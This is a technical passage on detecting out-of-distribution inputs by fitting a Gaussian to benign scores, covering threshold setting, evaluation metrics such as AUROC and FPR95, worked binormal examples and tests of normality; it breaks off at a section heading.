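# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by fitting a Gaussian to benign scores, and how such detectors are judged

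## Scores, fitted distributions and thresholds

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than the data a machine-learning system was built for. A classifier trained to sort photographs of animals will return the name of an animal even when given a photograph of a car, often with high confidence. An OOD detector runs alongside the classifier and should flag the car. Most OOD detectors compute a single number for each input, called the score, and flag the input if its score passes a threshold.

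One simple way to set the threshold uses only benign data, meaning examples known or assumed to be normal. The builder computes the scores of these examples, fits a Gaussian distribution to them, and flags any later input whose score would be improbable under the fit. Researchers have applied versions of this method to images that carry an attacker's hidden trigger, prompts for image generators, and the output of language models, and have also used it to test whether a model saw a given example in training. Below, "positive" means anomalous, and a higher score means more anomalous. Figures from sources with the opposite convention are converted, with a note.

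### Why fit benign data alone

Training an ordinary two-class classifier instead would require a representative set of anomalous examples, which is hard to collect. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that labelled anomalies are often unavailable, and those that exist rarely cover all the ways an input can be abnormal. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) note in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* that there can be infinitely many possible OOD examples. A classifier trained on last year's fraud may therefore miss new kinds of fraud.

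Training on known outliers can still help a detector find unknown anomalies. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, also assume that the real anomalies are unknown in advance, but they train the detector on a large, varied set of other outliers. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, this cut the share of benign images falsely flagged from 34.9% to 9.5%, with a threshold that caught 95% of the test anomalies. The case for using benign data alone is therefore strongest where no such set of outliers exists, or where the outliers would differ too much from what the detector will encounter.

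Ruff and colleagues define an anomaly as a point x at which the benign probability density p(x) is at or below some small value τ. Estimating that density directly for photographs or paragraphs of text takes a great deal of data, and the result can be badly wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, found that a leading density model trained on CIFAR-10 may assign higher likelihoods to pictures of house numbers than to CIFAR-10 images. Reducing each input to one score makes the estimation easy, since a one-dimensional Gaussian has only two parameters. But the detector will miss any anomaly whose score is typical of benign inputs, however well the Gaussian fits.

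### From benign scores to a threshold

The builder first chooses a score, such as a classifier's confidence, an entropy, or a distance from typical examples. If anomalies tend to produce low values, as they do with confidence, the builder negates the score so that anomalies tend to score high. The builder then computes the score on n benign inputs, preferably ones that the underlying model did not see in training, because a model often treats its training examples differently from new ones.

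From the scores s₁, …, sₙ come the two estimates that define the Gaussian fit:

mean: μ = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / n

standard deviation: σ = √( Σ(sᵢ − μ)² / (n − 1) )

A new input with score s has the z-value z = (s − μ) / σ, which is how many standard deviations s lies above the benign mean μ. If the fit is right, the share of benign inputs that score at least as high should be the upper-tail probability 1 − Φ(z), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

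Suppose the benign scores have mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and a new input scores 15. Then z = (15 − 10) / 2 = 2.5, and the upper-tail probability is about 0.6%, so roughly one benign input in 160 should score at least that high. The probability that this input is benign also depends on how common anomalies are and how they score.

A rule that flags low density, as in the formal definition above, flags scores far from the mean in either direction. A score of 5 is then as suspicious as 15, and the probability of a benign score at least that far from the mean doubles to 1.2%. The one-sided rule makes sense when there is a reason to expect anomalies only at the high end.

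To set the threshold, the builder chooses α, the share of benign inputs that may be falsely flagged, and finds the score above which that share of the fitted Gaussian lies. For α = 1% the z-value is 2.33 and the threshold is 14.65; for α = 5% the values are 1.645 and 13.29. The input with score 15 exceeds both thresholds, while an input with score 14 exceeds only the lower one. Ruff and colleagues recommend a larger α where missing an anomaly has serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis, and warn against it in monitoring tasks that process large amounts of data. With a million benign inputs a day, an α of 1% would produce 10,000 false alarms daily.

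The builder could also set the threshold by counting benign scores instead of fitting a Gaussian. With 1,000 benign scores, a threshold that ten of them exceed gives an empirical false alarm rate of 1%. Fitting a Gaussian becomes attractive at much lower rates, such as one false alarm in 10,000, because 1,000 scores are too few to set that threshold by counting. The Gaussian in the example puts it at 17.44, but 1,000 scores are also too few to check that value, so it depends almost entirely on the assumption that benign scores follow a Gaussian.

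The estimated mean and standard deviation can be wrong for two reasons. First, the supposedly benign data may contain unnoticed anomalies. If 2% of the data are anomalies with a score of 20, the mean in the example rises only to 10.2, but the standard deviation rises to 2.42 and the 1% threshold to 15.84, so the detector no longer flags the input with score 15. Second, normal data can change after the fit, for instance when a hospital buys scanners from a different manufacturer, and the old estimates then no longer describe it.

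The last step is to test the detector on data not used in any earlier step. Benign inputs show whether the threshold produces the intended false alarm rate, and a set of anomalies shows how many the detector catches. The benign sample has to be fairly large. Even with 1,000 inputs and a true false alarm rate of 1%, the expected number of false alarms is ten, but anything from about four to sixteen would be unsurprising.

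Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detectors, criticise earlier work for tuning methods on the test samples, which makes the results too optimistic. Their protocol uses 1,000 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images for tuning and the other 9,000 for evaluation. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, argue that the threshold should not be tuned on the test data either. In deployment, users have to pick one threshold without knowing which anomalies will occur, so an evaluation that picks a new threshold for each set of anomalies does not match how detectors are used.

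### What the metrics measure

Each tested input falls into one of four groups: flagged anomalies (true positives, TP), missed anomalies (false negatives, FN), falsely flagged benign inputs (false positives, FP) and benign inputs that the detector lets through (true negatives, TN). The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of anomalies that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign inputs that it flags:

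TPR = TP / (TP + FN)

FPR = FP / (FP + TN)

Lowering the threshold can raise the true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR) but never reduces either. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR against the FPR for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under that curve. AUROC equals the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random benign one, with ties counting half. It is 50% for a score that does no better than chance and 100% for one that separates the two groups perfectly.

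AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Since the z-value increases with the score, a one-sided detector has the same AUROC before and after the Gaussian fit, however poor the fit. The fit determines the threshold. AUROC also averages over thresholds that nobody would use, so a detector with a high AUROC can have a low detection rate at the threshold used in practice.

TPR at fixed FPR describes one point on the ROC curve. The evaluator sets the threshold so that a stated share of benign inputs, such as 1% or 5%, exceeds it, then reports the share of anomalies that also exceed it. The result depends on which anomalies are tested. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector by Liang and colleagues that uses a classifier's confidence, on a CIFAR-10 classifier at a 5% FPR. At the same threshold, it missed 4.3% of images from TinyImageNet (everyday objects), 11.4% from LSUN (scenes)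 and 50.9% from SVHN (house numbers).

Precision, TP / (TP + FP), is the share of flagged inputs that are anomalous. Unlike the TPR and FPR, it depends on how common anomalies are. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are anomalous, a detector with a TPR of 60% and an FPR of 1% flags 60 anomalies and 99 benign inputs, a precision of 38%. If only ten of the 10,000 are anomalous, precision falls to about 6%. Published precision figures therefore depend on the mix of anomalous and benign inputs in the test set. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, test with one anomaly for every five benign examples. Many papers also report AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against recall, which depends on the mix in the same way.

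Goodness of fit is how closely the fitted distribution matches the benign scores. It does not depend on anomalies, so a Gaussian can fit well even if the score does not separate anomalies from benign inputs. The practical consequence of a poor fit is a gap between the nominal FPR, which is calculated from the fit, and the achieved FPR, which the evaluator measures on new benign data. If 3% of new benign inputs exceed 14.65 in the example above, the achieved FPR is three times the nominal 1%. Formal tests of normality cover the whole shape of the distribution, while this comparison covers only one point in its tail.

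### The maximum softmax probability

Much of the present practice goes back to *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016). A neural classifier produces one raw output fᵢ per class, and the softmax function turns these outputs into probabilities that add up to one: pᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ). Hendrycks and Gimpel used the largest probability, the classifier's confidence in its answer, as the score. Negating this score makes higher values indicate more anomalous inputs. The method needs no retraining and no OOD examples, and it became the baseline for later detectors.

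It is a little surprising that the method works at all, because the probabilities are poor measures of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise into a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%. But real digits tended to get even higher confidence, and the AUROC for telling digits from noise was 90%. The AUROC for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes was 95%. The weakest result came from a program that labels parts of speech and was trained on newspaper text. Its confidence separated newspaper words from weblog words with an AUROC of only 61%. Hendrycks and Gimpel note that the weblogs were unusually close to the training data.

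They chose AUROC because it let them compare scores without fixing a threshold. Setting one requires deciding how many false alarms one missed anomaly is worth, and they had no basis for that decision. Accuracy misleads when one class is much more common, since a detector that never flags anything can still be right nearly all the time. They conceded that AUROC is not ideal when benign and anomalous inputs differ greatly in number, and also reported AUPR. When Humblot-Renaux and colleagues reviewed the field's metrics seven years later, they found no paper that omitted AUROC.

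### Two meanings of "FPR at 95% TPR"

In much image research, benign inputs are the positive class. A true positive is then a benign image that the detector accepts, and a false positive is an OOD image that it accepts. The popular metric FPR95, the false positive rate (FPR) at a 95% true positive rate (TPR), is the share of OOD images accepted when the detector accepts 95% of benign images. If anomalies are the positive class instead, the same quantity is the miss rate at a 5% FPR.

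Liang and colleagues count benign images as positive. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against cropped TinyImageNet images, they report that ODIN lowers the FPR at 95% TPR from the baseline's 34.7% to 4.3%. Both detectors falsely flag 5% of benign images, while the baseline misses 34.7% of the OOD images and ODIN misses 4.3%. This report counts OOD images as positive, so the TPRs at a 5% FPR are 65.3% for the baseline and 95.7% for ODIN. Subtracting each rate from 100% converts between the two conventions in either direction, with the FPR becoming the TPR and the TPR becoming the FPR. The 4.3% that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found for ODIN on TinyImageNet is the same quantity, which they list as a false negative rate because they also count OOD images as positive.

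Hendrycks and colleagues also call anomalies positive, but keep the label FPR95. Their 34.9% for the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10 is the share of benign images that raise a false alarm when the detector catches 95% of anomalies. The 34.7% above measures something else, and subtraction can't convert one figure to the other because they come from different points on the ROC curve. The two versions of FPR95 are equal if benign and anomalous scores both follow Gaussians with the same standard deviation, but otherwise they can differ widely. For example, if benign scores follow a Gaussian with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and anomalous scores follow one with mean 16 and standard deviation 4, the miss rate at a 5% FPR is 25%, while the FPR at a 95% TPR is 61%.

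Benchmarks still disagree about which class is positive. *OpenOOD* (2022) treats benign inputs as positive. In the later version of that benchmark, Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive but still define FPR@95 as the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) also call OOD inputs positive in *OpenMIBOOD*, a benchmark for medical images, but they measure the FPR at the threshold where the detector classifies 95% of benign data correctly. Read literally, that FPR is the share of benign inputs flagged as OOD, which would be 5% for every detector, so they presumably mean the share of OOD inputs the detector misses. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) keeps benign inputs positive.

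Hendrycks and Gimpel point out that AUROC stays the same if you swap the classes and reverse the sign of the score. FPR95 does depend on which class is positive, so readers need to know whether the 95% refers to benign inputs or to anomalies. Morteza and Li (2022), in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write out the formulas, with benign inputs as positive. They report that the softmax baseline on CIFAR-10, averaged over six OOD datasets, has an AUROC of 90.9% and an FPR95 of 51.04%, so at a 5% false alarm rate it catches slightly less than half of the OOD images.

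## One AUROC, different detection rates: a worked example

Two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares of anomalies at a low false alarm rate. The binormal model shows how large the difference can get. In this model, benign scores follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which is true of any Gaussian scores after conversion to z-values. Anomalous scores follow a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation s. *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (Gneiting and Vogel, 2018) describes the binormal model as by far the most common parametric model of ROC curves.

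### Two detectors with an AUROC of 92.1%

Let X₁ be a random anomalous score and X₀ a random benign one. The difference X₁ − X₀ is also Gaussian, with mean m and variance 1 + s², so

AUROC = P(X₁ − X₀ > 0) = Φ(m / √(1 + s²))

For the TPR at a false positive rate a, let z_a be the threshold that a share a of benign scores exceeds, such as 2.326 for a = 1%. The share of anomalous scores above that threshold is

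TPR = P(X₁ > z_a) = Φ((m − z_a) / s)

A "narrow" detector has anomalous scores with m = 2 and s = 1, and a "wide" detector has anomalous scores with m = 4.47 and s = 3. Both have an AUROC of Φ(1.414), or 92.1%.

| FPR | Threshold z_a | TPR, narrow detector | TPR, wide detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 97.7% | 93.2% |
| 5% | 1.645 | 63.9% | 82.7% |
| 1% | 2.326 | 37.2% | 76.3% |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 13.8% | 67.7% |
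| 0.01% | 3.719 | 4.3% | 59.9% |

At a 1% FPR, the wide detector catches twice as many anomalies as the narrow one, and at 0.1%, about five times as many. The narrow detector's anomaly scores cluster around 2, so the 0.1% threshold of 3.09 lies above most of them. The wide detector's anomaly scores are spread out, and many reach 5 or 10.

The two ROC curves cross at an FPR of 22%, where both detectors catch 89% of anomalies. At higher FPRs the narrow detector is slightly better, over a range wide enough to cancel its large deficit at lower FPRs. The part of the ROC curve below a 1% FPR covers only a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so it can contribute at most one percentage point to AUROC, however many anomalies a detector catches there.

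The two versions of FPR95 from the previous section rank these detectors in opposite orders. The miss rate at a 5% FPR is 36% for the narrow detector and 17% for the wide one. The FPR at a 95% TPR is 36% for the narrow detector and 68% for the wide one, because the wide detector's anomaly scores are so spread out that catching 95% of the anomalies requires a very low threshold. Membership inference attacks, discussed later, show a similar reversal on real data.

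A larger gap between the mean scores does not imply a higher AUROC either. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) compares scores meant to separate newborns' hospital records from those of intensive-care patients. The score with the largest ratio between the two groups' means, 1.7, had the lowest AUROC of the three main scores, 77.8%. The highest AUROC was 81.5%. In both groups, most values of the score with the largest ratio were near zero, with a long tail of high values.

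### Precision with 100 anomalies in a million inputs

Suppose a system processes a million inputs, of which 100 are anomalous. The other 999,900 are benign, so even a small FPR produces many false alarms.

| FPR | False alarms | Anomalies caught, narrow | Precision, narrow | Anomalies caught, wide | Precision, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,995 | 64 | 0.13% | 83 | 0.17% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 37 | 0.37% | 76 | 0.76% |
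| 0.1% | 1,000 | 14 | 1.4% | 68 | 6.3% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 4 | 4.1% | 60 | 37% |

At a 1% FPR, a reviewer has to check about 10,000 flagged inputs to find the 37 or 76 anomalies among them, depending on the detector. For half of the flagged inputs to be anomalous, the FPR has to be roughly a ten-thousandth of the TPR. The wide detector reaches this ratio at a threshold of about 3.85, where it still catches 58% of anomalies. The narrow detector needs a threshold of about 5.4, where it catches 0.03% and would most likely find none of the 100.

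The same detectors have much higher precision on a balanced test set. With equal numbers of benign and anomalous inputs, the narrow detector's precision at a 1% FPR is 97% instead of 0.37%. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning agents, pairs every anomalous score with a benign one from the same time step. It therefore uses AUROC, which does not depend on the proportion of anomalies, as its main threshold-free metric and the area under the precision-recall curve as a secondary one. This suits comparisons between detectors within the benchmark, but an operator cannot tell from either metric how many alarms will be false when anomalies are rare.

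### When the Gaussian fit changes AUROC

With a single score and a one-sided rule, a bad fit changes only the threshold, not the AUROC. Suppose the builder of the narrow detector aims for a 1% FPR but underestimates the benign standard deviation as 0.8. The threshold is then 1.86, which gives an actual FPR of 3.1% and a TPR of 56%. If the estimate is 1.5, the threshold is 3.49, the actual FPR is 0.02%, and the TPR is only 7%. AUROC is 92.1% in both cases. Benign scores with heavier tails than a Gaussian cause similar errors even when the estimated mean and standard deviation are exact.

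The fit does change the ranking, and therefore AUROC, when different inputs have different fits. Suppose a classifier labels images as cats or dogs, and benign scores have mean 0 for the "cat" label and mean 5 for "dog", with a standard deviation of 1 for each. Anomalies score 2 points higher than benign images with the same label, and the labels are equally common. On the raw scores, AUROC is 71.5%, because a benign image labelled "dog" usually outscores an anomalous one labelled "cat". Subtracting each class's benign mean raises AUROC to 92.1%. If the dogs' mean is misestimated as 4, AUROC drops to about 90%.

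The same applies to detectors that fit a separate Gaussian for each example and to those that combine several scores in a Mahalanobis distance. The fitted covariance determines how much each score counts in that distance, so changing the covariance can change the order of the inputs.

### The cost of flagging both tails

For benign scores with mean 0, flagging low likelihood in both tails amounts to ranking inputs by |x|, the absolute value of the score.

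The AUROC of this two-sided rule is the probability that |X₁| > |X₀|, which is the same as the probability that (X₁ − X₀)(X₁ + X₀) is positive. For the narrow detector both factors are Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 2, and they are independent of each other. Each is positive with probability Φ(√2) = 0.921. Their product is positive if both are positive or both negative:

AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855

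The two-sided rule thus lowers the narrow detector's AUROC from 92.1% to 85.5%. At a 1% FPR, half of the permitted false alarms come from the lower tail, which contains almost no anomalies, so the upper threshold rises from 2.326 to 2.576 and the TPR falls from 37% to 28%. At a 5% FPR, the TPR falls from 64% to 52%.

In return, the two-sided rule can also detect anomalies with unusually low scores. If half the anomalies had mean 2 and half had mean −2, the one-sided rule would have an AUROC of 50% and a TPR of 19% at a 1% FPR, while the two-sided rule would still have an AUROC of 85.5% and a TPR of 28%.

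A two-tailed detector measures distance from the estimated mean, so that estimate also affects the ranking. If the narrow detector's estimated mean is 0.5 instead of 0, AUROC falls from 85.5% to 72%. If it is −0.5, AUROC rises to 91%, even though the estimate is equally wrong, because the detector then behaves more like the one-sided rule that suits these anomalies. A higher AUROC is therefore not evidence of a better fit.

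### Why low benign likelihood is not the best test in general

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, identifies the best possible test when both distributions are known. Let p₀(x) be the benign density and p₁(x) the anomalous density. At any given FPR, no test has a higher TPR than the one that flags inputs with a large likelihood ratio

r(x) = p₁(x) / p₀(x)

*Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) gives the proof. The likelihood-ratio test flags inputs where r(x) exceeds a value η set by the permitted FPR. Another test with the same FPR has to leave out part of that region and flag a region elsewhere with equal benign probability. The part it leaves out has more than η times as much anomalous probability as benign probability, and the part it adds has at most η times as much. The other test therefore cannot catch more anomalies.

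Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, apply the lemma to OOD detection. AUROC and FPR95 depend on a score only through its ROC curve, so the likelihood ratio is optimal for both. They also point out that the ratio does not depend on whether the classifier gets an input right. They ranked fourteen uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 by how well they detected OOD images, and again by how well they found images where the classifier's avoidable error was large. The two rankings were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.18 for OOD images similar to the benign ones and 0.04 for very different ones.

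For the two Gaussians in the worked example, the logarithm of the ratio is

ln r(x) = x²/2 − (x − m)²/(2s²) − ln s

With s = 1 this simplifies to mx − m²/2, which increases with x for every positive m. The one-sided rule is then optimal, and the builder does not even need to know m, only that anomalies score higher. Benign likelihood alone treats scores of 2 and −2 as equally suspicious. Under the narrow detector's distributions, however, a score of 2 is about seven times as likely to come from an anomalous input as from a benign one, while a score of −2 is about 400 times as likely to come from a benign one. (These are likelihoods and leave out how common anomalies are.)

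With s = 3 and m = 4.47, the likelihood ratio is lowest at x = −0.56 and rises in both directions, so the best test flags both tails. At a 1% FPR, this raises the TPR by only 0.3 percentage points over the one-sided rule. Gneiting and Vogel prove that a ROC curve is concave exactly when the likelihood ratio never decreases as the score rises, which in the binormal model requires equal standard deviations. The wide detector's curve even dips below the chance line at FPRs above 98.7%. *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating medical ratings, reports that such "hooks" do not appear in binormal curves fitted to reliable data. The dip may therefore be an artefact of the Gaussian model, and it does not affect the results at the low FPRs in the table.

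Low benign likelihood is the best test if the anomalous density is constant, because r(x) then depends only on p₀(x). *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defends density-based detectors on this basis, since their AUROC is optimal in any representation where the OOD data are uniform. *FLatS* (2023), a paper on a likelihood-ratio detector, argues that most distance-based detectors can miss anomalies because they estimate only the benign density, which amounts to assuming that OOD data are uniform.

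The assumption also depends on how the builder measures the score. If benign scores x follow the standard Gaussian, their density peaks at x = 0. If the builder replaces every score with eˣ, the density peaks at the value corresponding to x = −1, so benign likelihood ranks the same inputs differently. The likelihood ratio doesn't change, because the transformation changes both densities by the same factor at each point.

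The ratio is difficult to use directly because it requires p₁. *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) calls the ratio the optimal choice but says the OOD density is hard to obtain, and turns to methods that use a proxy for it. If the anomaly could take many forms, there may also be no single best test. *Anomaly Detection with Density Estimation* (2020) makes this point about searches for unknown particles, where a procedure can be optimal for distinguishing the data as a whole from the expected background without being optimal for any particular new particle. In the worked example, the one-sided rule is the best test for m = 2 and close to the worst for m = −2. Choosing it therefore uses some knowledge of the anomalies, even though the Gaussian is fitted only to benign data.

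### A metric that takes the threshold into account

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues constructed nine imaginary detectors to show what AUROC does not measure. Three of them separate benign and anomalous inputs perfectly, so each has an AUROC of 100%. One of the three leaves a wide gap between the two groups of scores, so almost any threshold would work, but in another the groups nearly touch, and a small error in the threshold would cause many mistakes.

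Their proposed metric, the Area Under the Threshold Curve (AUTC), requires scores between 0 and 1. It plots the FPR and the miss rate against the threshold and averages the areas under the two curves:

AUTC = (area under the FPR curve + area under the miss-rate curve) / 2

A lower AUTC is better. A detector that gives every benign input a score of 0 and every anomaly a score of 1 has an AUTC of 0, and one that does not separate them at all has an AUTC of 0.5.

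The area under the FPR curve equals the mean benign score, and the area under the miss-rate curve equals one minus the mean anomalous score. AUTC therefore depends only on the difference between the two means, which is a poor guide to detection, as the hospital records showed. Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC. If the means are 0.2 and 0.8, AUTC is 0.2. Halving every score raises it to 0.35, although the detector can make the same decisions with half the threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity, and also that AUTC gives false alarms and misses equal weight and may penalise scores that are well calibrated as probabilities. They recommend reporting AUTC together with error rates at a fixed threshold.

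Their own results include a case where the worse detector has the better AUTC. They compared ODIN with SNGP, a classifier that uses an approximate Gaussian process in its last layer, on the TinyImageNet images. ODIN had the higher AUROC, 99.1% against 97.4%, and at a 5% FPR it missed 4.3% of the OOD images, while SNGP missed 14.1%. SNGP nevertheless had the better (lower) AUTC, 26.4% against 33.6%, mainly because it gives benign images scores close to 0. In favour of AUTC, they observe that moving the threshold changed the miss rate most on the OOD datasets with the highest AUTC. But for each detector, AUROC puts the three datasets in the same order as AUTC does, so it would have identified the same datasets as most sensitive to the threshold.

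Zhang and Du (2026), in *Bounded AUKS*, object to including every threshold. Their full-range metric, the area between the TPR and FPR curves, equals 1 − 2 × AUTC, so it ranks detectors the same way AUTC does. They tested it on two sets of photographs of manufactured products, in which detectors must locate defects pixel by pixel. The detector it ranked first came sixth by AUROC on one set and ninth on the other. They judge that the full-range ranking does not match the quality of the defect maps, and attribute this to thresholds so low or so high that the TPR and FPR are nearly equal.

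Their alternative averages TPR minus FPR over a limited range of thresholds set from benign test scores. The range starts at the median plus two median absolute deviations (the typical distance of a score from the median) and ends where a model of the upper tail predicts a 1% FPR. In the worked example, the metric gives 0.52 for the narrow detector and 0.77 for the wide one, so it distinguishes them. But the range stops at a 1% FPR, where both detectors have a precision below 1% when there are 100 anomalies in a million inputs. The evidence for the metric is also rather limited, since it relies largely on judging defect maps by eye.

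### Intrusion detectors that rank attacks highly and miss them

Guerra, Chapuis and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks and Evaluation Protocols Shape Conclusions in Provenance-Based Intrusion Detection*, found a large gap between AUROC and detection in computer security. The systems they tested record how processes, files and network connections interact on a computer, and give each process an anomaly score. The data came from four recordings of a US defence research exercise with simulated attacks. Guerra and colleagues set each threshold at the highest score of any benign process in the validation data. This rule needs no Gaussian, but it is very conservative. With 100,000 benign validation scores, only about one new benign score in 100,000 should exceed the threshold if normal activity has not changed. At that FPR, the narrow detector in the worked example would catch 1.2% of anomalies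 and the wide one 53%.

On the recording called Trace, the four learned detectors had AUROCs between 86.8% and 99.7%, but their average precision, which summarises precision across thresholds, was at most 6.2%. At the chosen threshold, they detected almost none of the attack processes. Magic had the highest AUROC, 99.7%, but an average precision of 0.6%. Both figures are possible because an AUROC of 99.7% means that, on average, 0.3% of benign processes score higher than an attack process. That is 300 out of every 100,000, enough to make precision low when there are only a handful of attack processes. Velox, a simpler detector, had the lowest AUROC of the four and the highest average precision.

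The threshold was part of the problem. When Guerra and colleagues lowered Velox's threshold to 30% of its original value, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) rose from almost zero to 16%, at an FPR of 0.26%. On another recording, Theia, their own detector Theseus had an AUROC of 99.4% but an F1 score of 25%. Lowering its threshold to 60% of the original raised the F1 score to 62%, at an FPR of 0.03%. They measured these gains on labelled test data, which an operator would not have when choosing a threshold. Magic's AUROC on Theia was 97.6%, less than two points below Theseus's. However, its average precision was 8.8%, compared with 55.1% for Theseus, and it detected nothing at its own threshold.

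They also tried a list of the program names and file paths that had occurred in training, and flagged every process that was not on it. This rule produces no ranking, so it has no AUROC. On all four recordings, it had a higher F1 score than every learned detector did at the chosen thresholds.

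## Testing whether benign scores are Gaussian, and what to do if they are not

A threshold of mean plus z standard deviations gives the intended false positive rate only if benign scores follow a Gaussian out to the threshold and beyond. Few benign scores lie that far out, so there is little data to check the fit where it matters most. The usual tests of normality depend mainly on the rest of the distribution, so a fit can pass them and still produce many times the intended number of false positives.

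### How much a wrong tail costs

Suppose the builder has estimated the mean and standard deviation of the benign scores exactly, but the scores follow a Student t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, a symmetric bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. Its standard deviation is √(5/3) ≈ 1.29, so the achieved FPR at a threshold z standard deviations above the mean is P(T > 1.29z). The last column of the table instead uses a skewed distribution, in which the logarithm of the score is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5.

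| Nominal FPR | z | Achieved FPR, Student t | Achieved FPR, log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.645 | 4.4% | 6.6% |
| 1% | 2.326 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.1% | 3.090 | 0.52% | 1.4% |
| 0.01% | 3.719 | 0.24% | 0.74% |

With the Student t, the achieved FPR is slightly below the nominal rate at 5%, but it is 1.5 times the nominal rate at 1%, 5 times at 0.1% and 24 times at 0.01%. A builder who checks the fit only at 5% would find nothing wrong. The log-normal is worse at every threshold because all of its excess lies in the upper tail.

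At a nominal FPR of 0.01%, the wide detector from the previous section had a precision of 37% with 100 anomalies in a million inputs. If the benign scores follow the Student t, the same threshold produces about 2,440 false alarms instead of 100, and precision falls to 2.4%.

### What each check is sensitive to

A histogram shows gross problems, such as two separate humps, strong skew, or many scores at a limit like 100% confidence, but it is nearly useless for checking the tail. For example, with 200 benign scores, a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2, the Gaussian predicts two scores above the 1% threshold of 14.65 and the Student t predicts three, a difference too small for a histogram to show reliably.

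A quantile plot (Q–Q plot) shows the tail better. The builder sorts the scores and plots the i-th smallest against the value expected at that rank under the fitted Gaussian, μ + σΦ⁻¹((i − 0.5)/n). If the Gaussian fits, the points lie close to a straight line. If the upper tail is too heavy, the points on the far right rise above the line. With 1,000 scores, the predicted largest score is about 16.6 under the Gaussian and 20.6 under the Student t with the same mean and standard deviation. With 200 scores, the predictions are 15.6 and 17.4, a difference that one odd score could produce by chance.

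The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest vertical gap between two cumulative curves:

D = max |Fₙ(s) − Φ((s − μ)/σ)|

where Fₙ(s) is the share of benign scores at or below s. The standard critical values assume that the builder fixed μ and σ in advance. Estimating them from the same scores pulls the fitted curve towards the data, so D comes out smaller and the test passes too easily. The Lilliefors correction supplies critical values for the estimated case. At the 5% significance level they are roughly 0.89/√n, instead of 1.36/√n.

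Even with the correction, the test is poorly suited to setting a threshold. The largest gap between the scaled Student t and the Gaussian is 3.8 percentage points, only 0.7 standard deviations from the mean. The gap at the 0.1% threshold is 0.42 points. With 200 scores, the Lilliefors critical value is 6.3 points, so the test can easily fail to reject this distribution. The critical value falls to 3.8 points at about 540 scores, or at about 1,260 without the correction.

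The Anderson–Darling test gives the tails more weight. It adds up squared gaps across the whole distribution and divides each by F(1 − F), where F is the fitted cumulative probability:

A² = n ∫ (Fₙ − F)² / (F(1 − F)) dF

This test gives a gap of a given size 250 times as much weight at the 0.1% threshold as at the median. It also needs its own critical values when the builder has estimated the parameters. Because it weights both tails equally, it may reject a fit because of unusually low scores that could never trigger a one-sided detector.

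The Shapiro–Wilk test is close to a numerical version of the quantile plot. Its statistic, W, compares two estimates of the variance. One is calculated from the sorted scores and the spacing expected of Gaussian data, and the other is the ordinary sample variance. W is near 1 for Gaussian scores and lower for skewed or heavy-tailed ones. The test often detects skew and heavy tails in smaller samples than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does, but common software gives reliable p-values only up to about 5,000 scores.

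Passing any of these tests means only that the sample contains too little evidence to reject a Gaussian. In a very large sample, the tests reject a Gaussian even when the deviations have no practical effect. Suppose a program rounds Gaussian scores with mean 10 and standard deviation 2 to one decimal place. Rounding creates gaps of up to about one percentage point between the scores' cumulative curve and the Gaussian's. With 100,000 scores, the Lilliefors critical value is 0.28 points, so the test decisively rejects the fit. But the FPR at a threshold of 14.65 is still 1%, because every score above 14.65 rounds to 14.7 or higher and so stays above the threshold.

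Counting held-out benign scores above the threshold avoids both problems because it measures the achieved FPR directly. With 1,000 held-out scores and a nominal FPR of 0.1%, the average number of false alarms is one if the Gaussian fit is correct and 5.2 if the scores follow the Student t. The chance of four or more false alarms is about 2% in the first case and 76% in the second. With 200 held-out scores the count is weak evidence, because even Student t scores produce no false alarms in 35% of samples.

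Small errors in the FPR are still hard to detect by counting false alarms. At a nominal FPR of 1%, the expected number of false alarms among 1,000 benign scores is 10 if the fit is correct and 15 under the Student t, but a correct fit would still produce 15 or more about 8% of the time. The quantile plot is useful alongside the count because it shows in which direction the fit fails and roughly where the failure begins.

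### How many benign scores are enough

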